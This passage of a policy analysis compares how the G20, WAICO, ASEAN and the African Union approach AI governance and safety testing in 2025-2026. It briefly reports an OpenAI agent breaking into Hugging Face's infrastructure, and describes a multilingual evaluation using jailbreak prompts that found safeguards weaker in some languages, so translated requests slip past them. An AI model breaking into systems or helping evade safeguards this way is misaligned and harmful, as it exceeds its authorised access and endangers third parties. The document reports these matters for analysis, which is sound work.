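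The ministers met in Cape Town on 30 September 2025 but did not agree on a declaration. The meeting ended in a chair's statement, which is weaker evidence of agreement, as with BRICS in May 2026. Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) attributes the failure to "key G20 Member States" that would not support the agenda. The organisation had worked closely with the task force, but it does not name those states there. In the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), South Africa called for AI governance with "meaningful participation of developing countries". The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, said the task force's work had "echoed" the statement that BRICS leaders had made in Rio that July. BRICS priorities thus reached the G20 through a BRICS member's chairmanship, but the G20 did not adopt them in an agreed text.

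### Johannesburg without the United States

The United States sent nobody to the leaders' summit in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025. It objected to South Africa's theme of "solidarity, equality, sustainability", which Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called anti-American. The other members adopted a declaration anyway. In its section on AI, leaders welcomed the task force's work and reaffirmed the 2019 principles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025).

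Sidiropoulos, who heads the South African Institute of International Affairs, concludes that a state cannot veto a G20 text by staying away. In practice, then, the consensus rule protects only members that take part. The leaders of China, Russia, Argentina and Mexico had also stayed away, and James Lindsay of the American Council on Foreign Relations, writing alongside Sidiropoulos, thinks the summit achieved nothing of substance.

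India asked for more at the summit. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI and said that systems affecting life, security or public trust must be "responsible and auditable". The proposal contradicted Washington's stated rejection of "centralised control and global governance of AI". Even if the other members had agreed to the compact, it would not have included the United States, which has authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

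### A smaller agenda for 2026

The United States took over the G20 chair in December 2025. In *America Welcomes a New G20*, Rubio (2025) set out three themes: cutting regulation, securing energy supply chains and "pioneering new technologies and innovation". He also reduced the structure to four working groups. The reduction is defensible, since the G20's own review had criticised its crowded agenda. Lindsay accepts that the administration may be right that focusing on core economic issues will keep the G20 relevant, but says other members will wonder whether Washington wants to work with them or simply to impose its views.

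Rubio also announced that South Africa would not be invited during the American year. He accused its government of ignoring American objections to G20 texts, obstructing negotiations, exposing the identities of American officials and tolerating violence against Afrikaners, the white minority descended mainly from Dutch settlers. He also attacked its economic policies. South Africa replied that a founding member needs no invitation, according to Channel Africa's *G20 Sherpa meeting was a success*. Every other member attended the first sherpa meeting in Washington that December, and Poland was the only full guest, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *S'Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting*.

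The United States' exclusion of South Africa weakens the idea that every G20 member holds a veto, because a host that controls the guest list can keep a member from objecting. The exclusion also breaks continuity, because the G20 relies partly on the past, present and next chairs working together, and South Africa was the past chair.

By the middle of 2026 the sherpas were drafting the leaders' declaration. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting': sources* (Patrick, 2026) cites two unnamed delegates who said American negotiators had tried to remove passages about gender, poverty and the shift to cleaner energy, and preferred a text about trade, foreign investment, crime, terrorism and immigration. The delegates' account suggests that Washington wanted a short text, but it gives no detail on AI.

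### What ministers agreed at Chapel Hill

Technology and commerce ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. China sent its science and technology minister, Yin Hejun. Several heads of AI companies addressed the meeting. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called on the officials to set up safety tests for AI systems. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta asked them not to restrict open-weight models.

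The ministers reached consensus. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20 has 21 members, so his figure matches the membership without South Africa.

Their G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement has six parts, on innovation policy, public services, skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. The sentence most relevant to international rules is in the introduction, where the ministers call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". They leave governments free to join international talks but encourage them to make their own decisions.

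On regulation, they favour "existing sector-specific regulatory approaches", with new rules for "novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address". For example, a health regulator would remain responsible for an AI system that reads scans, and a legislature would act only if health law left a gap.

The ministers repeatedly describe AI as "secure and trustworthy" without defining either word. They mention protecting people from risks but name no severe harm that a general-purpose model might cause. On standards, they write that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Competition can reveal which model writes the best software, but it does less to stop a model from helping its user attack someone else, because the victim doesn't choose the model.

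Some of the wording could still support safety work. The ministers say members should "advance measurement science for AI", the study of how to measure what AI systems can do. Without reliable measurements, no government could enforce a threshold based on a dangerous capability. The ministers also want "secure real-world testing and validation" of new technologies, though mainly as a step towards selling them. A reference to comparing "safety, performance, simulation, and testing data" is less relevant than it sounds, because it concerns using AI to streamline trade rules and avoid duplicate testing.

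Qualifying words probably made consensus easier. The ministers seek to address "unnecessary data localization mandates", or rules that keep data inside a country. Russia has such a rule for personal data, but it could sign by regarding that rule as necessary. The ministers also list "technology transfer requirements not on a voluntary basis", a long-standing American complaint about China, among possible barriers to trade.

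In the same week that China accepted the technology text, it objected to parts of the G20 finance ministers' statement on trade imbalances and debt, as MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports. Since it was willing to object there, its acceptance suggests that it found little to fear in the technology text.

The leaders' summit is due in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The leaders do not have to repeat any wording from the ministers' statement.

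### The same sovereignty with a different membership

The Chapel Hill statement, which the United States helped to write, has a good deal in common with the one that BRICS leaders wrote without US help and issued at Rio.

| Subject | BRICS leaders, July 2025 | G20 ministers, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National control | Each country's right to regulate AI | Members develop their own policies and preserve their sovereignty |
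| International governance | The UN at the centre | "International discussions", with no preferred body |
| New regulation | A matter for national law | Existing sector rules first, new rules for gaps |
| Technical standards | Should not shut out small companies or poorer countries | Should be open and not obstruct trade unnecessarily |
| Copyright | Fair payment and openness about models' inputs and outputs | Fair payment under each country's laws |
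| Access | Easier access to components and finance | Access to trustworthy models and voluntary sharing of knowledge |

The two texts differ most on the UN and are close on national control. BRICS leaders defended sovereignty partly against rules made by rich countries, while the United States defends it against rules made by international bodies. Both positions leave each government free to decide whether a frontier model needs any testing.

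The absence of Western states cannot by itself explain why BRICS asks so little of frontier developers, because the G20 includes those states and asks no more in its latest text. The consensus rule does not fully explain it either. It applied both in 2019, when ministers supported a safety principle with duties for AI actors, and in 2026, when they merely acknowledged the G20's "previous work on AI". American policy had changed in between. Iida recalled "very strong support" from the United States for the 2019 text, but in 2025 the American government refused to sign an international statement on AI at the Paris summit.

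Because the G20 works by consensus, any member can hold back a text, and which member does so can change after an election. The G20 includes the governments with the most influence over frontier developers, chiefly those of the United States and China, so a precise statement from it would carry unusual weight. Such a statement is hard to obtain because each of those governments can refuse wording that would constrain its own companies.

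### The argument over new AI bodies

Before Chapel Hill, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety. The ministers' final text neither proposes new bodies nor explicitly promises to avoid them. TechRepublic's headline *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* therefore overstates what they agreed, though their preference for existing regulators points in that direction.

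The American government's reasons are clearest in *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which the ministers supported alongside their statement. In the government's view, existing regulators already have expertise, legal powers and an understanding of risk in their own fields. A new AI agency would have to learn how aircraft fail, for example, which an aviation authority already knows. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who co-hosted the meeting, argued that governments should not treat every new technology "as a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

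The ministers also ask governments to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". If a medical system would save lives, more people die each month it waits for a new agency to approve it. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can tell which patients the system would have saved.

The Next Web also argues that the timing is wrong, because governments would be designing an institution around a technology that nobody understands well and staffing it for today's problems. Mistakes would be slow to correct, since the members of an international body must agree on any repair. A government that answers to its own voters can fix a bad law more quickly.

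The United States also has a commercial interest in this position, which is a reason to examine its arguments closely but does not make them wrong. It hosts most of the leading developers, and Insurance Journal notes that US goals largely match those of the developers. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told the outlet that competition from Chinese models had made the administration more eager to keep other countries within the American "tech ecosystem".

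The main reply is that sector regulators supervise how models are used, but some dangers come from the model itself. Suppose a general-purpose model can find and exploit flaws in banking software. The developer created that ability in training, before any bank bought the model, and the attacker may be in a third country. The bank's regulator can demand better defences, but it has no authority over the developer. TechRepublic similarly criticises the G20's approach for shifting the burden onto agencies ill-equipped for autonomous systems.

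Recent events lend the reply some support. Shortly before the Chapel Hill meeting, an OpenAI agent, a program that acts with little supervision, broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. A UN panel had warned that AI was developing faster than scientific understanding and government policy. That same week the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. International bodies can contribute warnings like this without regulating any company.

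New institutions need not be regulators. Von der Leyen's proposed panel would have collected evidence, and a body could carry out Hassabis's safety tests while leaving every decision about release to governments. The objection about sovereignty is much weaker against bodies like these. They might still be slow or badly designed, so supporters would need to propose a narrow task and a date for review.

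The United States and Europe may also be closer on substance than on institutions. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Axios that American and European safeguards often end up addressing the same safety concerns (*EU tech chief*, 2026). Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) describes tensions within the US government as well, between the Commerce Department and the White House's technology policy office.

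The Carolina Principles allow new regulation for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". A model's ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon is a strong candidate, because no sector regulator is responsible for it before the model's release. A government that wanted to require tests for that ability could cite the Principles, which the United States sponsored and China accepted.

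## What does the World AI Cooperation Organization add?

Unlike BRICS, WAICO has a treaty and a permanent staff. It also includes 24 states that belong to neither BRICS nor the SCO. Its aims include safe AI, but its first priorities are training, business contacts and support for the UN.

### From a Chinese initiative to a treaty

China set out the ideas behind WAICO in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which it resubmitted to a UN commission in *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025). In the initiative, China says AI brings great opportunities and risks that are hard to foresee, and asks states to give development and security equal weight and to build governance through dialogue. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles: respect for national sovereignty over AI, and the development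 of AI as a global public good under the UN framework.

China followed this in 2024 with a plan to help developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference released a longer governance plan the same day. Xinhua published it as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which again describes AI as an international public good.

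WAICO could provide public goods, such as published safety test results that every country could use. It could also provide club goods, which are reserved for members. Outsiders would gain little, for example, if it trained only officials from member states.

Ma Zhaoxu of China's foreign ministry said in 2025 that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). Over the following year, China promoted the idea abroad, including at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in November. In June 2026, China was still inviting all parties to join (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Before the signing ceremony, no country had formally announced that it would join (Stan, *World AI Cooperation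 Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

On 16 July 2026, just under a year after Li's proposal, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Governments rarely accept a demanding treaty this quickly, so the speed suggests the agreement requires little of them.

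### What the founding agreement contains

The table combines summaries of the agreement by SESEC, RCC and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Subject | What the summaries contain |
|---|---|
| Legal status | An independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter |
| Aims | Cooperation on AI and its governance, wider access, a smaller digital divide, lower risks, and safe and ethical AI |
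| Seat | Shanghai |
| Accession | Open to any state |
| Observers | The Council may admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation |
| Council | Takes decisions and may create subsidiary bodies and working groups |
| Secretariat | Carries out the Council's decisions |
| Standards | Harmonising technical standards is a main function; no power to make them binding |
| Voting | Nothing |
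| Budget | Nothing |
| Entry into force | Nothing |
| Withdrawal | Nothing |
| Inspection | Nothing |

The last five rows are therefore open questions. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), likewise says that little is known about how WAICO will work or who will fund it. CEIAS interviewed her and two other experts for *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026).

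The voting rule matters most for safety. Under consensus, the earlier rough calculation gives a proposed sentence a 14 per cent chance of acceptance by all 38 members. Under majority voting, members without AI companies could adopt a rule for frontier developers against China's wishes. China therefore has good reason to prefer consensus, though smaller members may also want it as protection against pressure from larger ones.

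Funding will affect the staff's independence. If China provides most of the budget, it can influence the programme by choosing which projects to support. Small, equal contributions from every member would reduce that influence but leave little money for expensive work such as testing models.

Signing a treaty shows that a state intends to join, but the state is normally bound only once it ratifies. Treaties usually take effect after a set number of ratifications. The SCO's charter took about a year to take effect, but WAICO's treaty could take much longer if it needs twenty ratifications rather than, say, five. China had ratified by November 2026, before any other member. In the summer, WAICO also appeared to be some way from appointing a leader. SESEC reported on 7 August that WAICO was still settling its leadership, and the Chinese foreign ministry's announcements of the July signings do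 not name a secretary-general.

WAICO's withdrawal terms will affect how much its rules constrain its members. If a government can leave at short notice, it risks little by joining, but it can also leave to avoid any rule it dislikes.

WAICO's role in harmonising standards is also vague. Its staff might write new standards, recommend existing ones, or help members coordinate their positions in the international bodies where governments and companies already write standards. Coordination would take the fewest resources and could have the widest effect, because companies in non-member states also use those bodies' standards.

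### Who signed

SESEC lists the 37 states that had signed by early August. The Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 in November, so one more appears to have signed.

| Other memberships | Signatories |
|---|---|
| BRICS and the SCO | China, Iran, Russia |
| BRICS only | Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, South Africa |
| SCO only | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Neither, in Asia | Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Vietnam |
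| Neither, in Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Neither, in Latin America and the Caribbean | Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Neither, in Europe and the Caucasus | Georgia, Serbia |

Seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed, all except India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. India is also the only SCO member that has not signed.

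The 24 states outside BRICS and the SCO include very small ones such as Lesotho and Dominica. None of the 24 has its own seat in the G20, though the African Union represents the African states there. WAICO therefore reaches well beyond the governments that already negotiate AI texts in the other groupings.

The organisation adds much less technical capacity. China is the only signatory with a frontier AI company, and SESEC describes most members' technological capabilities as limited. The organisation can help these governments use and regulate AI, but its influence over how developers build the most capable models depends mainly on China.

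### India and others that stayed out

India sent a delegation led by a joint secretary, a senior civil servant, to the 2026 World AI Conference but did not join WAICO. This matched its approach before the 2025 SCO summit in Tianjin, when Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body* reported that India would welcome SCO language on AI cooperation but would stay out of WAICO to keep its strategic autonomy. India was also preparing to host its own AI summit, where it could promote inclusive governance without joining a Chinese-led body.

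The usual explanation for India's absence is political. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, in the magazine India's World, attributes it to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to the state of relations between the two countries. This is the magazine's interpretation, as it quotes no Indian official on the decision. The Week (2026) called India's position "peculiar" because India was about to host a BRICS summit where many guests would be WAICO signatories.

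Staying out of the organisation does not keep Chinese AI out of India. According to India's World, Indian companies already use Chinese open-weight models to save money, and some start-ups begin with American models and then switch to Chinese ones. India's own alternatives have been slow to arrive. In the financial year that ended in March 2026, the government spent 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees it had allocated to AI.

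India's World also reports that China plans to expand WAICO through BRICS and the SCO. India can use the consensus rule to stop either grouping from endorsing WAICO in its declarations, but it cannot stop other members from joining individually, as most have.

Singapore has explained more fully why it has not yet joined. Its ministry for digital development, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 9 September that the government had received an invitation and would consider it alongside its other work with China and on AI. The minister said the decision depended on WAICO's objectives, areas of common interest, what it added to existing partnerships and Singapore's overall interests. The minister was also asked about Pax Silica, an American programme on AI and supply-chain security, and declined to compare it with WAICO. Singapore talks to the United States about cybersecurity and to China about digital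 policy, and it appears to want to keep both relationships.

The United States, Japan, Britain and every EU member are absent too. The American absence is unsurprising, because at the G20 the US government opposed new institutions for governing AI. Many governments that stayed out of WAICO are still willing to discuss AI in Shanghai. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that followed the signing.

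### An open forum or an instrument of Chinese influence?

Supporters argue that WAICO includes countries that others have left out of AI governance. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said at the launch, according to Xinhua. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution for the future of AI. In a 2025 editorial, excerpted in Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance*, the journal *Nature* said a body to coordinate AI regulation was in every country's interest and urged governments to "get on board".

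The membership list partly supports this argument, because most signatories don't belong to BRICS, the SCO or the G20. But they all belong to the UN, which has its own Global Dialogue on AI governance, so WAICO has to offer them more than another forum for discussion to be worth joining.

Practical help may be enough to attract developing countries. Xi also used the July conference to promise them training places and regional AI centres, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). In June 2026 the American government briefly stopped foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, according to India's World. Blablová thinks changes like this could make China look like the steadier partner.

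Critics see the same offer as a way to spread Chinese influence. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system. Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that Beijing is building parallel institutions under its own leadership. He objects particularly to *cyber sovereignty*, the principle that each state controls the internet and technology within its borders, because in his view it frees governments from international human rights law. He argues that WAICO could matter without replacing other forums, because its members could get used to China's approach and then promote it in more influential bodies.

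The critics have a strong case because China proposed the organisation, hosts it, ratified first and has announced new signatures through its own foreign ministry. However, the signatories include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, large democracies with their own interests. BRICS leaders also defended digital sovereignty at Rio under Brazil's chairmanship, so China did not have to persuade these governments of the idea through WAICO.

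An organisation open to every state can still serve its host, so it is more useful to ask what kind of influence China would gain from WAICO. Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that Beijing is moving from infrastructure and related technical standards towards a broader effort to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance. On this view, WAICO's guidelines could matter a great deal because China could use them to shape those norms.

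To Blablová, WAICO looks mostly like a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks that treating it mainly as a norm-setting body "might be the wrong starting point". WAICO could help China find new partners, gather support for its positions at the UN and open markets for its AI. Rules and standards might then spread along with the models and infrastructure that members adopt, with little need for a formal document.

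Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, takes a third view, between these two. He describes China's approach as "selective shaping", in which China concentrates on areas where it has an advantage, such as standards, training and coalitions of developing countries, and does not try to redesign all of AI governance. The legal scholar Heng Wang uses the same phrase in a paper summarised in International Law Reporter's *China's Approach to International AI Governance* (2025). He contrasts China's active role in AI with its entry into the World Trade Organization, when it adapted to rules that others had written.

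The priorities that SESEC lists fit Blablová's account best so far. The first is capacity building, the second is a platform to match suppliers of AI with customers, and the third is support for the UN, including carrying out its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The list does not include the technical and ethical guidelines that Ma had described as the starting point. A treaty body can change its priorities, though, and the Council has not yet had the chance to set its own.

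### What a permanent staff could do

BRICS and the G20 depend heavily on whoever holds the chair. A new chair can drop its predecessor's projects, as the United States did when it cut back the G20's working groups. A permanent secretariat can keep records, collect reports from members and continue a project for several years. Caster says institutions also train officials, coordinate research and build lasting networks between meetings. Over time, he says, this work affects what governments accept as good practice.

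Incident reporting is a simple example of what a secretariat can do that an annual summit cannot. If 38 governments each arranged to warn every other one directly, they would need 703 separate links, but they would need only 38 if they reported through a secretariat. If one member discovered that criminals were using a popular model to attack hospitals, the secretariat's staff could alert the rest the same day.

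The Council can also create working groups, so it could set up one on safety testing, apparently without amending the treaty. Admitting observers could bring in technical experts from countries that do not want to join. Singapore or India might find observer status easier to accept than membership.

Testing would still require skilled people and computing power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* treats China's shortage of advanced chips as a problem for safety evaluation as well as for training and running models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for instance, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any one AI chip holds. Most members could not test a model that large alone, which is a reason to share a laboratory, but the computing power required would also make the laboratory expensive.

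### The place of safety in the work programme

Safety is part of WAICO's stated purpose, but none of its three work priorities mentions it. According to Blablová, the organisation presents safety and governance largely as a matter of giving AI capabilities to states that lack them. This approach addresses the real danger that a few countries keep the benefits for themselves, but it offers developers no guidance on what to do about a model that can help someone make a biological weapon.

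Xi's speech at the conference went further in places. He called for technological monitoring and emergency response systems and said AI should remain under human control, according to Chatham House, which cautions that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. A response system could still be useful in any country if it helped governments act quickly when a model caused harm. But Xi was setting out Chinese policy, and the Council would have to adopt his ideas before they became part of WAICO's work.

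India's World reports that the conference also produced a Chinese initiative on "mutual trust" and interoperability between AI agents. Standards for agents could improve safety if they required every agent to identify the person or company responsible for it, because investigators could then trace an agent that broke into a computer system. Standards that only helped agents exchange data would mostly benefit commerce.

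Blablová sees a more direct opportunity in testing. She cites studies in which the safeguards of some leading Chinese models were easier to bypass than those of comparable Western models. If WAICO encouraged stricter tests, the benefits would grow as more countries adopted Chinese models. Participants at a discussion of the summer's AI summits also generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed in addition to governments' AI safety institutes (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026). A WAICO laboratory would be credible as an independent evaluator only if it published poor results for Chinese models as readily as for American ones.

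WAICO could begin such tests on open-weight models without inspection powers. It could then warn members about weak safeguards before they use a model in a hospital or a ministry. To test a Chinese model before release, however, WAICO would need early access from the developer, and China is the only member with the authority to require it.

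## Have ASEAN and the African Union gone further on safety?

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has eleven members, has gone further than BRICS or the SCO. It has published detailed guidance on managing AI risks, and its leaders have agreed to create an AI safety network. The African Union, with 55 members, has a continental AI strategy that covers risk but is mainly about development. Neither body has a frontier developer among its members.

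### ASEAN's guides

ASEAN's digital ministers approved a voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao (2026), called it a "baseline standard" for the region. The Guide's seven principles include safety, robustness and accountability, much like the G20's principles of 2019. Unlike the G20, ASEAN also explains how an organisation can apply them.

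A company that follows the guide makes named staff responsible for its AI systems, assesses the risks of each use, and decides how closely people should supervise it. A bank might require an employee to approve every loan refusal, while a film service could let its recommendations run unsupervised. The guide includes a risk assessment template, which a regulator with few specialists could turn into questions for a supplier.

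This method suits systems with a single purpose but is harder to apply to a frontier model, which one customer may use to write advertisements and another to find software flaws. The company also does the assessment itself, and nobody outside has to check it.

In January 2025, ASEAN ministers approved a supplement on generative AI that comes closer to frontier safety concerns. It describes six risks, including disinformation, fraud, leaks of private data and bias. It recommends policies in nine areas, including independent testing, incident reporting and research on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Singapore had used the same nine areas in its own framework a year earlier. A small member with expertise can therefore supply much of a regional text, even when decisions require consensus.

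Ministers also approved a roadmap to help members put responsible AI into practice by 2030. None of these documents binds companies, and binding rules come instead from national parliaments, such as Vietnam's, which passed an AI law in December 2025.

### The safety network

ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on an AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The declaration reaffirms a shared interest in AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). The network will share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The network will be voluntary and non-binding. The risks CADE lists from the declaration are misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity among members.

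Malaysia led the work on the ASEAN AI Safety Network and will host its secretariat. Malaysia's digital ministry consulted the other members and carried out a feasibility study before the leaders met, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). The network will support two existing groups of officials, one on digital policy and one on AI governance. A council of senior ASEAN officials will set its direction, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025).

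It is less clear who will pay. CADE reports that the leaders left their ministers to decide the funding model. If Malaysia paid for most of the work, the network would depend on one country's budget, much as WAICO may depend on China's.

The network has been slow to start. In December 2025, the US-ASEAN Business Council expected the network's headquarters to open early in 2026. Digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January and confirmed Kuala Lumpur as the seat, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). But in July, Kao still said only that the network "will be formally established within this year". By then, nine months after the leaders' decision, ASEAN had chosen a city and a structure, but the technical work was still to come.

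The delay may be ordinary for ASEAN. It launched a regional computer emergency response team, which shares warnings about cyberattacks, in October 2024. At their May 2026 summit, leaders were still welcoming "progress in operationalising" the team, according to the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026). Even so, the team gives the safety network an existing channel for warning members about AI incidents.

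The passages on digital policy, cybersecurity and AI in that statement do not mention the safety network. The leaders gave more attention to AI for small firms and supported a Philippine proposal for a hub to offer these firms tools and advice. Kao said a leaders' declaration on AI for small firms was due in November. He also expected members to sign a legally binding digital economy agreement that month that covers cooperation on AI.

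### What ASEAN's shared computer could do

In the same statement, the leaders welcomed ASEAN's first shared high-performance computing facility, which is open to every member and delivers 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 million billion operations a second. At that speed, it would take about 750 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in the hypothetical rule above, so ASEAN cannot use it to build a frontier model.

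Testing a small model takes far less computation. Suppose officials put 6,000 questions to an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and each answer runs to 500 tokens (word fragments). The model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it writes, so the answers require about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Even at 1 per cent of its full speed, the facility could do that in about an hour. For a model of this size, people who can write good questions and judge the answers in Thai or Khmer would be scarcer than computing power.

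### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers from member states, endorsed the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in Accra in July 2024. The strategy covers five areas: benefiting from AI, building capabilities, minimising risks, encouraging investment and cooperating across borders. Its first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up governance, writing national strategies and raising money. Larger projects are to follow from 2028.

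The African Union's strategy starts with the risks AI poses in Africa. Developers train most models on data from elsewhere, so a medical system may work badly for African patients, and a language model may handle African languages poorly. The strategy also covers job losses, disinformation, privacy and threats to local cultures. It recommends that members adopt technical standards for safe and secure AI, which could include tests of powerful models, but it does not set a capability level at which testing should begin.

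Many African Union members had no national AI strategy when the continental one appeared. Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda, Senegal and Benin had already published theirs, and Kenya followed in March 2025, but most of the 55 members still had none that year. A national strategy is also weak evidence that a government can test a model, because testing requires specialists, computing power and access to the system, and a ministry can write a strategy without any of them.

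Membership of the international network of AI safety institutes is a better, though still rough, guide to testing capacity. Kenya was the only African country among its founding members in November 2024, and Singapore was the only one from ASEAN. Other countries in both regions may have capable university researchers, but their governments were not in the network, which was the main intergovernmental group for comparing test methods.

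Since Accra, the most prominent proposals have been about money and institutions. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments called for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund and announced an Africa AI Council. The fund's stated purpose was to build infrastructure, companies and skills, though it would be large enough to pay for many testing laboratories. By August 2026, thirteen African Union members had signed the WAICO treaty, so some of their training may come through Shanghai.

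### Testing models in Malay and Kiswahili

The clearest example of joint testing in regional languages came from the safety institutes' network. Singapore led the exercise, and Kenya took part along with Japan, Australia, Canada, South Korea, Britain, France and the EU. They published the results in 2025 as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

The testers checked whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. They chose ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and translated more than 6,000 prompts. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They gave the prompts to two open-weight models, and both a separate AI model and human speakers of each language graded the answers.

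The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The AI grader was also less reliable in some languages, so a laboratory that relied on automatic grading could pass a model that should have failed. Literal translation also caused problems, because a request that is plainly criminal in one country may sound odd or harmless in another. The testers recommended adapting prompts to local culture and giving human graders clearer instructions.

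These findings matter beyond the two regions because, if a model's safeguards are weaker in Malay, a criminal in any country can translate a request into Malay and the answer back. But the exercise measured whether models refused, not how much help they could give someone making a weapon. To measure that, testers would need experts in biology or cybersecurity and, ideally, a version of the model without safeguards.

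Singapore had already run a related exercise in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. Participants from nine Asian countries, five of them in ASEAN, tried to get four language models to produce cultural stereotypes. More of their successful attempts were in regional languages than in English. This does not prove that the models were more biased in those languages, since the number of successes also depends on how often people tried each language.

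ASEAN and the African Union did not organise these tests, but both could copy the method. ASEAN's network could extend it to Khmer, Lao or Burmese, languages in which few commercial developers have reason to test their models thoroughly.

### Compared with the larger groupings

| Body | Shared technical work | Guidance for regulators | Influence over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | Shared computing facility; safety network in preparation | Two guides and a roadmap, with a risk template | Requests from individual members |
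| African Union | Mostly left to members; Kenya joins international tests | A strategy covering laws, skills and standards | Requests from individual members |
| BRICS and the SCO | Research group, standards agreement and SCO roadmap | Broad guidelines | China's authority over Chinese companies |
| WAICO | None yet; the Council can create working groups | Technical and ethical guidelines proposed | China's authority over Chinese companies |
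| G20 | Support for research on measuring AI | The 2019 principles and the Carolina Principles | American and Chinese authority over their own companies |

ASEAN's lead is clearest in practical guidance. An official in Vientiane buying an AI system can learn more from ASEAN's guides than from the Rio statement, because the guides describe procedures as well as values. Its lead in technical work is smaller, since its safety network is new and BRICS also has a research group. ASEAN and the African Union have less influence over developers than all the other groupings.

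### Safety without a frontier developer

ASEAN has agreed on a body for AI safety and BRICS has not, which may be because ASEAN has no frontier company to protect. When BRICS drafts a sentence on testing, China has to consider how it would affect Moonshot or Alibaba. Size cannot explain the difference, since both groups have the same number of members and work by consensus.

It probably also helped that the network is voluntary, since a government gives up little by joining a body that cannot require anything of it. Members also have reasons to be cautious about stricter rules, because they want AI companies to build data centres and train workers in their countries. Having no local developer removes one objection to safety language, but the attention to small firms in May suggests that it does not make safety a priority.

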